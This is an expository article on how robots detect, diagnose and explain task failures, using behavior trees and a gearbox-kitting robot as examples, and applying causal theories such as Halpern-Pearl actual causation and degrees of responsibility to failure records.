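# Explaining why a robot failed, and the information such explanations need

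## How robots carry out tasks and detect failures

A mobile robot in a workshop assembles kits of gearbox parts. It drives to a table, takes a screw out of a bin with its single arm and drops it into the caddy, a tray with compartments, while a human coworker keeps the bin full. Suppose the robot stops at the bin and plays the message "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." The coworker has to decide what to do. Researchers who work on explaining robot failures study what the robot should tell the coworker and what information it would need to do so.

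From the name of the failed action, "detect screw", the coworker can tell where in the task the robot stopped, but not why it failed or what to change. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, use this robot to show that one failed action can call for different kinds of help. If the screws are beyond the arm's reach, the coworker should move the bin closer. If something blocks the camera, the coworker should clear the view. In one of the cases they staged, the bin was empty and needed refilling. A coworker who guesses wrong may refill a full bin, and the robot will fail again.

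### From a goal to single actions

*Building The Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that divides the gearbox robot's work into four levels. The goal is a complete kit of two screws, a large gear, a small gear, and the top and bottom of the gearbox. Subgoals are jobs such as picking a screw or placing it in the caddy. Each subgoal consists of steps. For example, picking a screw involves moving to the screw station, detecting a screw and picking it up. Each step consists of actions, the smallest units that the program runs. To detect a screw, the robot raises its torso, points its camera at the table and runs the detection software, which outputs the screw's position and orientation.

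Perception, planning and movement all depend on the camera's estimate of the screw's position. One action converts this estimate into a pose for the gripper, and a motion planner then computes a path that keeps the arm clear of obstacles. The planner would normally reject any path on which the gripper touches something, so another action removes a four-millimetre cube from the planner's obstacle map where the screw should be. If the estimate is off by a centimetre, the hole is in the wrong place. LeMasurier and colleagues point out that the planner also relies on the screw staying where the camera found it. If somebody moves the bin after detection, the planner can compute a valid path to a place where there is no screw.

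Placing parts correctly also depends on navigation. If the robot parks slightly off its mark at the caddy table, some of the caddy may fall outside the camera's narrow field of view, and Han and colleagues note that the robot may then put a part in the wrong place. An onlooker would blame the arm, although the error began with where the robot parked.

### Behavior trees

A behavior tree is a tree-shaped program that determines which action a robot runs at each moment. Game developers created the method for computer characters, and Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, describe it as widely used in robot control. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) explains how the trees work. The root sends out a signal, called a tick, at a regular rate. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it immediately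 returns Running, Success or Failure to the node above it. The nodes at the bottom perform actions or check conditions, and the nodes above them route the ticks.

Four nodes, simplified from the gearbox robot's program, are enough to show how this works:

```
Retry (up to 3 attempts)
└── Sequence
    ├── detect screw
    └── pick screw
```

A sequence ticks its children from left to right, moving to the next child only after the current one returns Success. It returns Success if every child succeeds, or Failure if any child fails. A retry node has a single child, which it runs again after a Failure. According to the documentation of ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, the node stops as soon as the child returns Success or after a set number of failed attempts.

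A fallback node does the opposite of a sequence. It ticks its children from left to right until one returns Success, and it returns Failure only if all of them fail. Han and colleagues placed a fallback at the top of the screw-picking program. Its first child is the entire subtree for fetching a screw, and its second is a request for a human to intervene.

Suppose the bin is empty. A tick passes down through the retry node and the sequence to "detect screw", which returns Running while the detection software works, as do the nodes above it. The software finds no screw, so "detect screw" returns Failure, and the sequence returns Failure without ticking "pick screw". The retry node runs the sequence twice more with the same result, then returns Failure itself, and the fallback at the top ticks the node that asks for help. Each parent on the way up receives the same value, Failure, that it would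 have received if the lens were covered or the camera driver had crashed. An algorithm published by Han and colleagues can still search the tree for the node that failed and name it in a sentence.

Retry nodes also hide failures. If the second attempt works, the node above receives Success, just as it would after a clean first attempt. Rostamnia and colleagues stress that a tree can recover only in ways that somebody wrote into it beforehand, as conditions, fallback branches or recovery routines. Allowing three attempts makes sense when a camera occasionally misses a screw, but if the bin is empty, the second and third attempts are useless.

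How soon a behavior tree detects a change depends on the type of sequence. In the classical form that Colledanchise and Ögren describe, every tick also goes to the children to the left of the running one. In their example, a robot is carrying a ball to a bin when somebody takes the ball out of its hand and puts it on the floor. The condition "ball close" then returns Failure, and the robot stops heading for the bin and approaches the ball again. *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024) calls only sequences of this kind "reactive", and its ordinary sequence ticks only the running child. If a bin moves after the robot has detected it, an ordinary sequence returns no Failure until "pick screw" fails to pick one up. The failed action is then "pick screw", even though the arm reached the planned position.

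### Preconditions and silent failures

A precondition is something that must be true for an action to work. For "pick screw", the screw must be within reach and the gripper must be free. Before each action, the code of *EvoPlan* (2026), a planning system for mobile robots, tests the action's preconditions against a stored description of the world and issues the message "precondition-failed" if one does not hold. It then computes a route and checks it against safety limits. A blocked route produces "route-blocked" with the name of the route, and one too close to a pedestrian produces "no-safe-approach" with the names of the robot and the person. The planner can use these messages to choose differently.

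These messages are much more informative than the bare value Failure, but someone has to define each one in advance, and the experiments with EvoPlan used only the two route messages. After the robot carries out an action, the software marks the intended effects as true because its model lists them, without separately checking that the skill produced them.

Some failures go undetected when they happen. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans written by language models, separates immediate failures from latent ones. An immediate failure violates a precondition and blocks the action. A latent failure violates no precondition and shows up only later, sometimes too late to undo. In the robot manipulation tests of *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), misplaced objects made up 49% of all failures, and 93% of those came from programs that finished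 without an error. Roughly 46% of all failures were therefore misplacements that raised no error.

The share varies a lot by task. When the task was to hang up a tool, 45% of failures were refusals by the planning software. These refusals came with a message that could help explain the failure, in most cases that none of the candidate grasps had a feasible path.

### Detecting, diagnosing and explaining

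Detecting a failure means establishing that something went wrong, diagnosing it means finding the cause, and explaining it means telling a particular person the cause in a form they can use. Engineers build these as separate functions. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) points out that logged data helps with later analysis but does not by itself reveal a problem while the robot is working, so a dependable robot also needs monitoring, fault detection and fault diagnosis.

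Detection starts with a failure, and diagnosis has to work back to its cause. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, use "fault" for whatever puts the system into a bad state, "error" for the bad state and "failure" for the resulting departure from correct service. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* supplies an example: the fault is an overexposed camera image, the error is that the detector misses a white glue bottle, and the failure is that the bottle is absent from the robot's list of objects. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research in which the link between symptom and cause was often unclear even to trained roboticists.

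Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, avoided that difficulty by simulating failures and choosing their causes. When their robot cannot find an object, the object may be hidden or missing, the instruction may use a name that the robot's software lacks, or the light may be too dim. The robot detects the same failure in each case, but each cause needs a different repair. They assume that a correct repair counts as one retry, a wrong repair as ten, and a question to a human as three. If the human answers correctly 80% of the time, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. This threshold depends on the assumed values, and falls to 24% if a question counts as six retries.

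A robot can also have enough evidence to detect a failure but not to diagnose it. Pathak and Krishna made objects slip from a gripper by using a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A program trained on force readings identified the correct cause 99% of the time, while the best program trained on camera images did so about 55% of the time. They note that this gap comes partly from their choice of causes, since a camera does not show weight or friction.

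A useful explanation depends on who receives it. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of medical robot failures and people's reactions to them, separates errors that originate inside the robot from errors as the user experiences them, and a user may experience a failure while every component works correctly. A technician may want to know the camera's exposure setting, while a coworker is better off hearing that the lamp over the bin is too bright. Even a correct explanation may not lead to a repair, because in Honig and Oron-Gilad's model the person must also notice the message, understand it and be able to act on it.

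### Planning failures and execution failures

A robot can fail by choosing the wrong action or by carrying out the right one badly. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A robot that must put an object into a cabinet closes the door first, then tries to insert the object through the closed door. This is a planning failure, even though the robot closed the door perfectly. In an execution failure, the gripper approaches the correct mug but closes beside the handle and rises without the mug.

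In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) list the kinds of planning and execution failures they used to train a failure detector. Planning failures include missing steps, steps in the wrong order and steps that contradict each other. Execution failures include a gripper that never closes and a grasp that misses. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) keeps the two categories separate by counting an action as missing only if the robot omitted it, not if it tried and failed.

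An onlooker cannot always apply the distinction. "Wrong object" appears on both lists in Guardian. The gearbox robot may pick up the wrong part because the plan named the wrong part, or because two parts of similar height look alike to its depth sensor. These errors look the same to an onlooker but need different repairs. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that developers cannot tell from a failure rate without recorded causes whether to improve the model or its connection to the robot.

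### Robots without named steps

The gearbox robot is modular, with separate software for perception, planning and movement, and an engineer can inspect what each part passes to the next. A neural control policy is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. π0.5, one such policy tested by Zhang and colleagues, receives one camera image, eight numbers that describe the robot's state and a sentence telling it, for example, to put both moka pots on the stove. It outputs ten actions, each with seven numbers that specify how to shift and turn the hand and whether to open or close the gripper. The robot executes eight of these actions in 0.4 seconds, and then the cycle repeats.

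That cycle has no equivalent of a "detect screw" node that could return Failure, so people define the steps themselves. Zhang and colleagues divided each task into stages, such as grasping a pot and moving it to the stove, and had two experts mark the type and stage of every failure, with a third to settle disagreements. They caution that the labels describe observable behavior and do not establish causes inside the policy. "It failed at the grasp" is therefore a viewer's judgment about a neural policy, whereas the gearbox robot's program returned the failure as a value.

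Many robots fall between these designs. Pacaud and colleagues tested their detector on a system in which a language model writes the plan and a learned policy carries out each part of it. An engineer can read in the plan that the robot was supposed to grasp the mug, and can check whether that step was sensible. But if the grasp missed, the engineer can't tell why from the plan, and faces the same difficulty as with a neural policy that runs the whole task.

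## Why a record of failed actions does not name the cause

Han and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds the failed node in a behavior tree and answers three questions: "Was there anything wrong?", "What went wrong?" and "How was the failure handled?" The robot's answer contains the word "because", but the word only introduces the name of another failed action.

### How the algorithm answers "What went wrong?"

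The algorithm starts at the node that is running when the person asks. It moves up the tree from parent to parent until it reaches a node that is handling a failure. This can be a fallback whose first child has failed, or a retry node that is already repeating its child. The algorithm then searches the branches below that node and stops at the first action or condition with the status Failure. It inserts the names of the task the robot could not do and the failed action or condition into a fixed sentence.

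One of the gearbox robot's jobs is to insert a large gear into a chuck, the clamp that holds a part while a machine works on it. A fallback node named "insert large gear" first tries a series of actions. One of them, "look at chuck", points the camera at the clamp. Suppose this action fails, the robot begins to pull back its arm, and a bystander asks what went wrong. The algorithm climbs from the arm movement to the fallback, finds that its first child, the series of actions, failed, and searches that branch until it reaches "look at chuck". The robot answers, "I could not insert large gear because look at chuck failed." If the action fails again on a retry, the robot adds "I am retrying for attempt 1 to go insert large gear" before the same sentence.

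Han and colleagues give several more answers of this kind. When the robot cannot raise its upper body, it says, "I could not detect chuck because lift torso failed." When it closes its gripper and finds no screw there, it says, "I could not go pick screw because check if grasped failed." Each time, the words after "because" name a smaller action or check inside the larger one. The bystander learns how far the robot got, but not whether "look at chuck" failed because a motor in the robot's neck stalled, because the software that drives the motor crashed, or for some other reason.

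The "because" is correct. The failure of "lift torso" did make "detect chuck" fail, and a technician who hears the sentence can go straight to the torso. But the failure of "lift torso" needs explaining just as much, and the tree has nothing below "lift torso" to search.

The algorithm can also miss failures because it searches upward only within the current subgoal. If the robot had trouble picking up a screw and has since moved on to placing it, the robot answers "Nothing went wrong" unless something has failed in the new subgoal too. When several actions have failed below the same node, the robot's answer names only one of them.

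A separate algorithm answers the question "Why are you doing this?" by searching up the tree for the larger task that the action serves, as in "I look at chuck roughly in order to detect chuck." Searching down the tree finds the smaller action that failed. Both answers consist of node names, because the algorithms use only the names, types and statuses of nodes and the number of attempts. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, call this work foundational but find little causal content in it. Among its questions about what the robot is doing and trying to achieve, they count only "Why are you doing this?" as causal, and they note that its answer refers to a single node higher up the tree. The method also cannot explain why the robot did not do something else.

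### Researchers who pointed out the gap

Zhao Han and Holly Yanco, who helped build this system, wrote with LeMasurier and colleagues in 2024 that it could explain which action had failed but lacked enough information to explain why. They attributed the problem to this missing information, not to the search or the wording of the sentence. To supply the information, they added assumption checkers, which monitor conditions that the program relies on. A message that names only the failed action can also mislead people. When the bin was empty, about half of the viewers who heard such a message concluded that the bin held screws the robot could not detect.

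Three years earlier, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) made the same point in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* about a method that told users which actions a robot could not achieve. They wrote that "explaining what is unattainable is insufficient" for people without technical training. These people also need to know why the robot cannot achieve an action, or they cannot help it recover.

Das and colleagues used the example of a simulated robot that carries objects, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot has seven actions, and its software keeps a number for each: 0 while the action is running, 1 when it is complete and −1 when it has failed. If "detect" is −1, the carton may be behind something, or it may not be there. If the robot fails to plan a path for its arm, the carton may be too far away or too close to other objects. They paired each cause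 with a remedy. None of these remedies is among the robot's own actions, so a person has to choose the right one.

Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write explanations. Besides the seven status numbers, it received the robot's distance from the object, the object's distance from its neighbours, and whether the object was in the area where the robot was working. After training on kitchen scenes, the network produced exactly the right sentence for about 82% of the failures in an office. It was good at recognising that the arm's path planning had failed, but it often confused the two possible causes. Das and colleagues suspected that the network had trouble distinguishing some of its measurements and would need more training data. The status numbers already identified the failed action, but the network had to infer the cause from the distances.

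Newer systems still store failures as a list of nodes. *LLM-HBT* (2025) extends the behavior trees of several cooperating robots while they work. Each robot puts its failed nodes in a queue, and a central program then decides whether the same robot can solve the problem with an extra action or another robot should take over. The program bases this decision on information from outside the queue, namely a shared view of the surroundings and of every robot's state.

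Some engineers describe the same problem in their daily work. *The accountability gap in ROS2*, a thread on a forum for robot developers, opens with the complaint that recordings show what a robot did, but people almost always reconstruct the reason by hand. Another developer in the thread traces faults with a tree viewer and printed console messages. Several participants were promoting their own recording tools, so the thread is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

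### Two causes, one record

A better search algorithm would not close this gap, and the reason lies in what a node returns. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) defines the return status of a node as a function *r*. Its input is a state *x*, a list of numbers that describes the current situation, and its output is Running, Success or Failure. The states in which the node fails form its failure region:

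*F* = { *x* : *r*(*x*) = Failure }

This region can contain an enormous number of states. A program that stores only the word "Failure" records that *x* was in the region, but not which state it was.

Suppose two causes, A and B, leave exactly the same record. A procedure that reads only the record receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer. If that answer is A, it is wrong whenever B was the cause. Choosing at random does not help, because the procedure would choose A equally often whichever was the cause. The argument applies to a search algorithm, a large neural network or an experienced engineer that has only the record and general knowledge to go on.

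The gearbox robot's bin can serve as an illustration, with invented odds and invented sensors. The robot looks for a screw and finds none, for one of three reasons:

- The bin is empty.
- Somebody moved the bin out of the camera's view before the robot looked.
- A box in front of the camera blocks the view.

In all three cases the program stores the same line:

```
detect screw: FAILURE
```

If the three causes are equally likely and never occur together, a helper who has only this line has a one in three chance of choosing the right fix first, whether she refills the bin, puts it back or clears the view. Interpreting the line more carefully cannot improve her chances.

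An extra sensor reading can. Each of the three readings below separates two of the three pairs of causes.

| Extra reading | Empty or moved? | Empty or blocked? | Moved or blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scale built into the bin | Separates them | Separates them | Does not |
| A switch under the bin's usual place | Separates them | Does not | Separates them |
| A sensor for objects close to the lens | Does not | Separates them | Separates them |

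Suppose the robot has only the scale. One time in three, the scale shows no load, and the helper knows she has to refill the bin. The other two times, she must guess between a moved bin and a blocked view, and she will be right half the time. She is therefore right in 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 of cases. With any two of the three sensors, she is right every time if the sensors work. For example, if the scale shows a load and the switch shows that the bin is in its place, something must be blocking the view.

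In a real workshop, the possible causes are rarely equally likely. If the bin is empty in 80% of these failures, a helper who always refills it will be right 80% of the time. This policy is sensible, but it relies on experience with earlier failures, and the helper will make the wrong repair whenever somebody has moved the bin. A robot that always reported "the bin is empty" would be right just as often without diagnosing anything.

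The argument applies only to causes that leave identical records, and a more detailed record can distinguish some of these causes. Suppose the program records the result of every attempt. A coworker's hand passing in front of the camera may produce one failure followed by a success, while an empty bin produces three failures in a row. An engineer can tell these two records apart, but three failures could also come from a moved bin or a box that keeps blocking the camera.

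People can also get information from outside the record. A coworker standing next to the bin, for example, can look into it. Das and colleagues distinguish external causes, which are visible in the robot's surroundings, from internal causes such as hardware and software faults, which usually are not. A record that omits the cause is therefore a bigger problem when the fault is internal, or when the person diagnosing it reads the log a day later in another building.

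### Would a finer tree name the cause?

A roboticist could object that the bin example works only because "detect screw" is such a large step. If she divided it into smaller steps, the name of the failed one would reveal more, and she could keep dividing until the name practically stated the cause. On this view, why the robot failed is just a more detailed account of what failed, and a detailed enough tree would record it.

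The objection is partly right. Suppose the roboticist replaces "detect screw" with three nodes in a sequence:

```
Sequence
├── check that the view is clear
├── find bin
└── find screw in bin
```

The first node fails if a box blocks the camera, the second if somebody has moved the bin, and the third if the bin is empty. The three causes now leave different records, so the helper can identify the right one every time instead of one time in three.

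The new nodes help because of what they test. "Find bin" checks something the old node never reported separately, so it adds information just as an extra sensor reading would. Dividing a step without testing anything new only shows more precisely when the failure happened. If the roboticist split an arm movement into ten segments, she might learn that the arm stopped in the seventh, but not whether it hit a box or its motor overheated.

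A sequence stops at its first failure, so a sequence of *n* actions or checks can produce at most *n* different failure records. If there are *m* equally likely causes, with *m* at least as large as *n*, even the best procedure can identify the right one in at most *n*/*m* of cases. With three nodes and three causes, this limit is 100%. But "find screw in bin" may also fail because of glare on the metal, because a loose label covers the screws, or because the detection software was trained to recognise a different type of screw. There are then six causes but still only three records, so if all six are equally likely, the helper can again be right at most half the time.

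The roboticist can add checks for glare and loose labels, but these will help only with causes that she has thought of and that the robot can sense. The added checks would also make the tree harder to turn into a useful answer. Han and colleagues left out retry nodes and levels with duplicate names before generating explanations of what the robot was doing, because their trees had become so deep.

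Even a finely divided tree ends in nodes that run a piece of code and return a status, and the tree does not record what happens inside that code. This limits even a well-chosen check such as "check if grasped". Its failure shows that there is no screw in the gripper, which is more useful than knowing that "look at chuck" failed. But it does not show whether the fingers closed beside the screw, the screw slipped out, or the screw was never where the camera located it.

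Dividing a failed step into finer ones doesn't reveal the cause when an earlier step wrongly returned Success. If the robot parked badly and part of the bin is outside the camera's view, as can happen with the caddy, dividing "detect screw" into twenty nodes would not reveal the parking error. The roboticist would have to add a node that measures the robot's distance from the mark, and put it in the navigation part of the tree, where nothing appeared to go wrong.

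Other causes are not actions of the robot. The bin may be empty because the coworker ran out of screws, perhaps due to a late delivery. A tree of robot actions has no node for the delivery, however small its steps are.

Love and colleagues show what engineers have to add to a tree before software can name a condition behind a failure. In a small example, a tree contains a check followed by an action, and the action never runs. Their system finds two explanations. The first is that the check failed, which follows from the structure of the tree. The second is that a variable the check reads was false. To find the second, the system needs a declaration of which variables each node reads and a stored history of their values. It can trace the cause further back only if someone has also described how the variables affect one another.

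For the gearbox robot, the two explanations would be "because detect screw failed" and "because there were no screws in the bin". The second requires a variable for the contents of the bin and a way to measure it. If the robot has the variable but no measurement, its software can list an empty bin as a possible cause, but it can't establish that the bin was empty this time.

### Passing up reasons from the motion planner

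Sometimes the robot's software has already found a reason for a failure, but the behavior tree discards it. Han and colleagues point to the motion planner and suggest using the MoveIt Task Constructor, a software library that divides an arm movement into stages, such as planning a path or moving the gripper to a set position. The result of each group of stages could be passed up the tree as a reason why the whole movement succeeded or failed. If the planner finds that the arm would hit something on the way to its target, the robot could report that an obstacle is blocking the path.

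Han and colleagues propose the same for driving, where the robot could report an obstacle on the floor. This should be easier because the navigation software of ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, already uses behavior trees. They also suggest showing people the robot's perception results and planned movements on a monitor or with a projector. They left all of these ideas for future work and did not test them.

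Han and colleagues' robot often could not grasp a caddy that stood too close to a wall, because its gripper has to point downwards and its arm is too short to reach that far in that position. A bystander who doesn't know the robot is unlikely to guess this, and Han and colleagues admit that even roboticists sometimes misjudge what a robot can do. If a planner reported that the caddy was out of reach, the bystander would know to move it.

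Unlike adding more steps, having a node report the reason for a failure lets it return more than three values. The same failed action can then be recorded as "Failure: out of reach" or "Failure: path blocked", so software that reads the record can tell the two causes apart.

However, the planner can give reasons only for its own failures. When the bin is empty, "detect screw" fails before the planner has a screw to plan for, so the planner cannot explain the failure. Planners for robot arms also often search by trying many random positions. If such a planner runs out of time, it may report "no path found" even though a path exists, so that message can mean either that the arm is blocked or that the search ended too soon.

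A planner's reason for rejecting a path can also be wrong if its map of obstacles is wrong. If noise in the depth camera adds an obstacle to the map in empty space, the planner will reject a path through that space and the robot will report an obstacle that does not exist. The record would be the same if a coworker had left a real box there. To tell the two cases apart, the robot would need information from outside the planner, such as a second camera view from a different angle.

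## What counts as the cause of a failure

When noise in a robot's depth camera adds a false obstacle to the map and the planner finds no path to the bin, an engineer could blame the planner, the map, the noise or the manager who bought the camera. All four answers may be true. The engineer needs a definition that excludes false answers, and then a reason to choose among the true ones.

Roboticists have written little about either. Hellström (2021), in *The relevance of causation in robotics*, reviewed the field and found that much of it depends on cause and effect without mentioning them. A planner, for instance, chooses actions for their effects. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) still describes the use of causal reasoning in robotics as uneven, with most work on handling objects. The definitions come from philosophy, law and computer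 science.

### The but-for test

On the simplest definition, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test. In one of Hellström's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up in the middle of the night and wakes its owner. She would have stayed asleep if the cleaner had stayed off. This is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. By the same test, a box in front of the gearbox robot's camera caused the failure if everything else was in order, because the robot would have found the screw without the box there.

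Too many things count as causes under this test. The robot would not have failed at the bin if nobody had switched it on that morning, or if the company had never made gearboxes. Hellström notes that nobody can have cirrhosis without a liver, but that it makes no sense to say the liver caused the disease.

The but-for test also misses some causes. If ten soldiers shoot a man, and he would have died even if any one of them had not fired, then by this test no single soldier caused his death. The same problem arises when a robot has two faults and either one alone would have made it fail.

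### General and singular causes

"Glare makes the detector miss screws" is a general claim about a type of event, while "Glare made the detector miss this screw at 10:14" is a singular claim about one event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls the cause in a singular claim an actual cause.

Engineers can test a general causal claim by changing the supposed cause and observing what happens. Hellström's condition for *C* to cause *E* is *P*(*E* | do(*C*)) > *P*(*E*), where do(*C*) means making *C* happen rather than waiting for it. Suppose the gearbox robot fails more often when the air conditioning is running. Sunny afternoons may explain both, since they heat the room and put glare on the screws. If the engineer switches the air conditioning on at random times and the failure rate stays the same, she can rule out the air conditioning as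 a cause.

Such a test measures an average, which can hide what happened in individual cases. Hellström imagines a medicine that makes all men healthier and all women sicker, so a trial with equal numbers of each finds no effect. A brighter lamp might likewise help the camera see black plastic gears but cause glare on shiny screws. Even a true general claim doesn't establish the cause of a particular failure, so a helper who always refills the bin is sometimes wrong. Hellström thinks claims about individual events are probably more useful to a robot, but says much of the theory came from economics, where researchers mostly study populations.

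Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, sort robots' explanations by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's three-step "ladder of causation". The lowest step, seeing, lets a robot estimate how likely a failure is in bright light. The next, doing, lets it predict what will happen if somebody dims the lamp. Only the top step, imagining, lets it work out whether this morning's attempt would have succeeded under a dimmer lamp. The question of whether the lamp caused this failure belongs on that top step. Marfil and colleagues put Han and colleagues' behavior-tree explanations on the middle step.

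### A blocked view and a distant bin

Suppose a box blocks the camera's view of the bin, and the bin is also beyond the arm's reach. The program runs detection first and reaches for a screw only if it has found one. Detection fails, so the program stops before the arm moves. Most people would say the robot failed because of the box, but the box does not pass the but-for test, because without it the robot would have found a screw, reached for it and failed anyway. The distance does not pass either, since the box would still have blocked the view if the bin had been closer.

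Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles cases like this. They revised it in 2005 after a counterexample, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. To use it, the engineer first writes a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. Here five variables are enough, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

```
V  the view is blocked
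D  the bin is too distant
S  detection fails:    S = 1 if V = 1
R  reaching fails:     R = 1 if D = 1 and S = 0
F  the task fails:     F = 1 if S = 1 or R = 1
```

In this run *R* is 0. The arm did not fail to reach the bin, because it never tried.

Write *M* for the model, *u* for the outside circumstances that fix *V* and *D*, and *φ* for the failure, here *F* = 1. The sign ⊨ means that a statement is true in the model under those circumstances, and ¬ means "not". The expression [*X* ← *x*′] means that somebody sets *X* to the value *x*′ and then works out the other variables from their rules. *X* can be one variable or several. On Halpern's 2015 definition, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of *φ* if it meets three conditions:

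- Factuality: *X* = *x* and the failure both happened, or (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ *φ*.
- Dependence under a contingency: there is a different value *x*′, and a set *W* of other variables with observed values *w*, such that the failure would not have happened if *X* had been *x*′ while *W* stayed at *w*. In symbols, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*.
- Minimality: no smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

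The set *W* may be empty, and the second condition is then the but-for test. The engineer can check both candidates by working out the model under different changes:

| Change | *V* | *D* | *S* | *R* | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear the view | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear the view, hold *R* at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the bin closer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
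| Clear the view and move the bin closer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blocked view is an actual cause of the failure. Both occurred, and the third row shows that clearing the view while holding *R* at its observed value of 0 prevents the failure. The cause is also minimal, since *V* is a single variable.

The distance is not an actual cause. If the bin had been closer, the box would still have made detection fail, and *S* = 1 is enough for the task to fail. Holding other variables at their observed values can't change that. The distance is not part of a larger cause either. Clearing the view and moving the bin closer would together prevent the failure, but the blocked view alone already meets the first two conditions, so minimality excludes the pair.

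Halpern's example has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 versions allow us to imagine that Billy never threw. The 2015 version does not, because it allows only values that the variables really had, such as the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle.

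A coworker who is told only the actual cause will clear the robot's view, but the robot will still fail because it can't reach the bin. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026), which applies the definition of an actual cause to components inside neural control policies, calls a fault like the blocked view persistent because repairing it alone does not prevent the failure.

### Degrees of responsibility

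Under the definition, something either is a cause or is not, but a cause seems to matter less if a second fault would have produced the failure anyway. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed measuring this difference as a degree of responsibility. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of his voters has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the victory, because he would have lost if that voter had changed sides. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to change sides before any one vote mattered, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

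Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a version that fits the 2015 definition. If *X* = *x* is a cause or part of one, its responsibility is

1/*k*, where *k* is the smallest possible value of |*X*| + |*W*|

Here |*X*| is the number of variables in the whole cause and |*W*| is the number held at their observed values. Anything that is not part of a cause, such as the distance, has responsibility 0. For the blocked view, the engineer changes *V* and holds *R*, so *k* = 2 and the responsibility is 1/2. If ten later steps would each have failed as well, the engineer would have to hold all ten, and the blocked view's responsibility would drop to 1/11.

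The degree of responsibility depends on which definition she uses. Chockler and Halpern's original formula counts only variables whose values are changed from their actual ones. *R* was already 0, so holding it at 0 doesn't count, and the blocked view would have responsibility 1.

There is some evidence that people judge roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, describes experiments in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's formula was better than a plain but-for test at predicting how participants divided responsibility among the players.

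All of this assumes that the engineer knows the facts. If she does not, she can average the responsibility over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that only the view was blocked and 40% likely that the bin was also out of reach. The expected responsibility of the blocked view is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 1/2) = 0.8. The expected responsibility of the distance is 0, although there is a 40% chance that the robot will fail again after she clears the view. Chockler and Halpern call the average the degree of blame when it is based on what someone believed before acting. A coworker who put the box down with no idea that it could block a camera would have a degree of blame of 0, no matter how much the box contributed to the failure.

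### Two causes that act at once

The order of the steps made the difference between the box and the distance. Suppose that the robot instead tests the view and the distance together before it starts, using a separate sensor for the distance, and refuses to start if either test fails. Now *F* = 1 if *V* = 1 or *D* = 1, and neither condition takes effect before the other. If the engineer changes only one, the other still stops the robot. The engineer has to change both to prevent the failure, so the blocked view and the distance together are the cause, and each part has responsibility 1/2.

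The answer is different again for a third program, in which the robot only has to check whether the bin contains any screws. It looks with the camera and, if the view is blocked, feels inside the bin with its gripper. This check fails only if the view is blocked and the bin is out of reach. Either clearing the view or moving the bin within reach would have made the check succeed, so the blocked view and the bin's position are each a but-for cause with responsibility 1.

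| Program | Blocked view | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detects, then reaches | Actual cause, 1/2 | Not a cause, 0 |
| Tests both before starting | Part of a joint cause, 1/2 | Part of a joint cause, 1/2 |
| Looks, or else feels | Actual cause, 1 | Actual cause, 1 |

The box and the bin are in the same places in all three rows. An observer who saw the workshop but not the program could not tell which answer was right.

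Alechina and colleagues apply the definition to plans that several agents carry out together. If a plan needs two tasks and nobody does either, the two omissions are jointly the cause of its failure. With *n* undone tasks, each omission has responsibility 1/*n*. Calculating this can be slow, because a model with 30 other variables has more than a billion possible sets *W*, and no known method for causal models in general avoids a search that can grow this fast. But they proved that if only one combination of earlier steps can establish each task's preconditions, a program can find both the causes and their responsibility in polynomial time, which makes much larger plans manageable.

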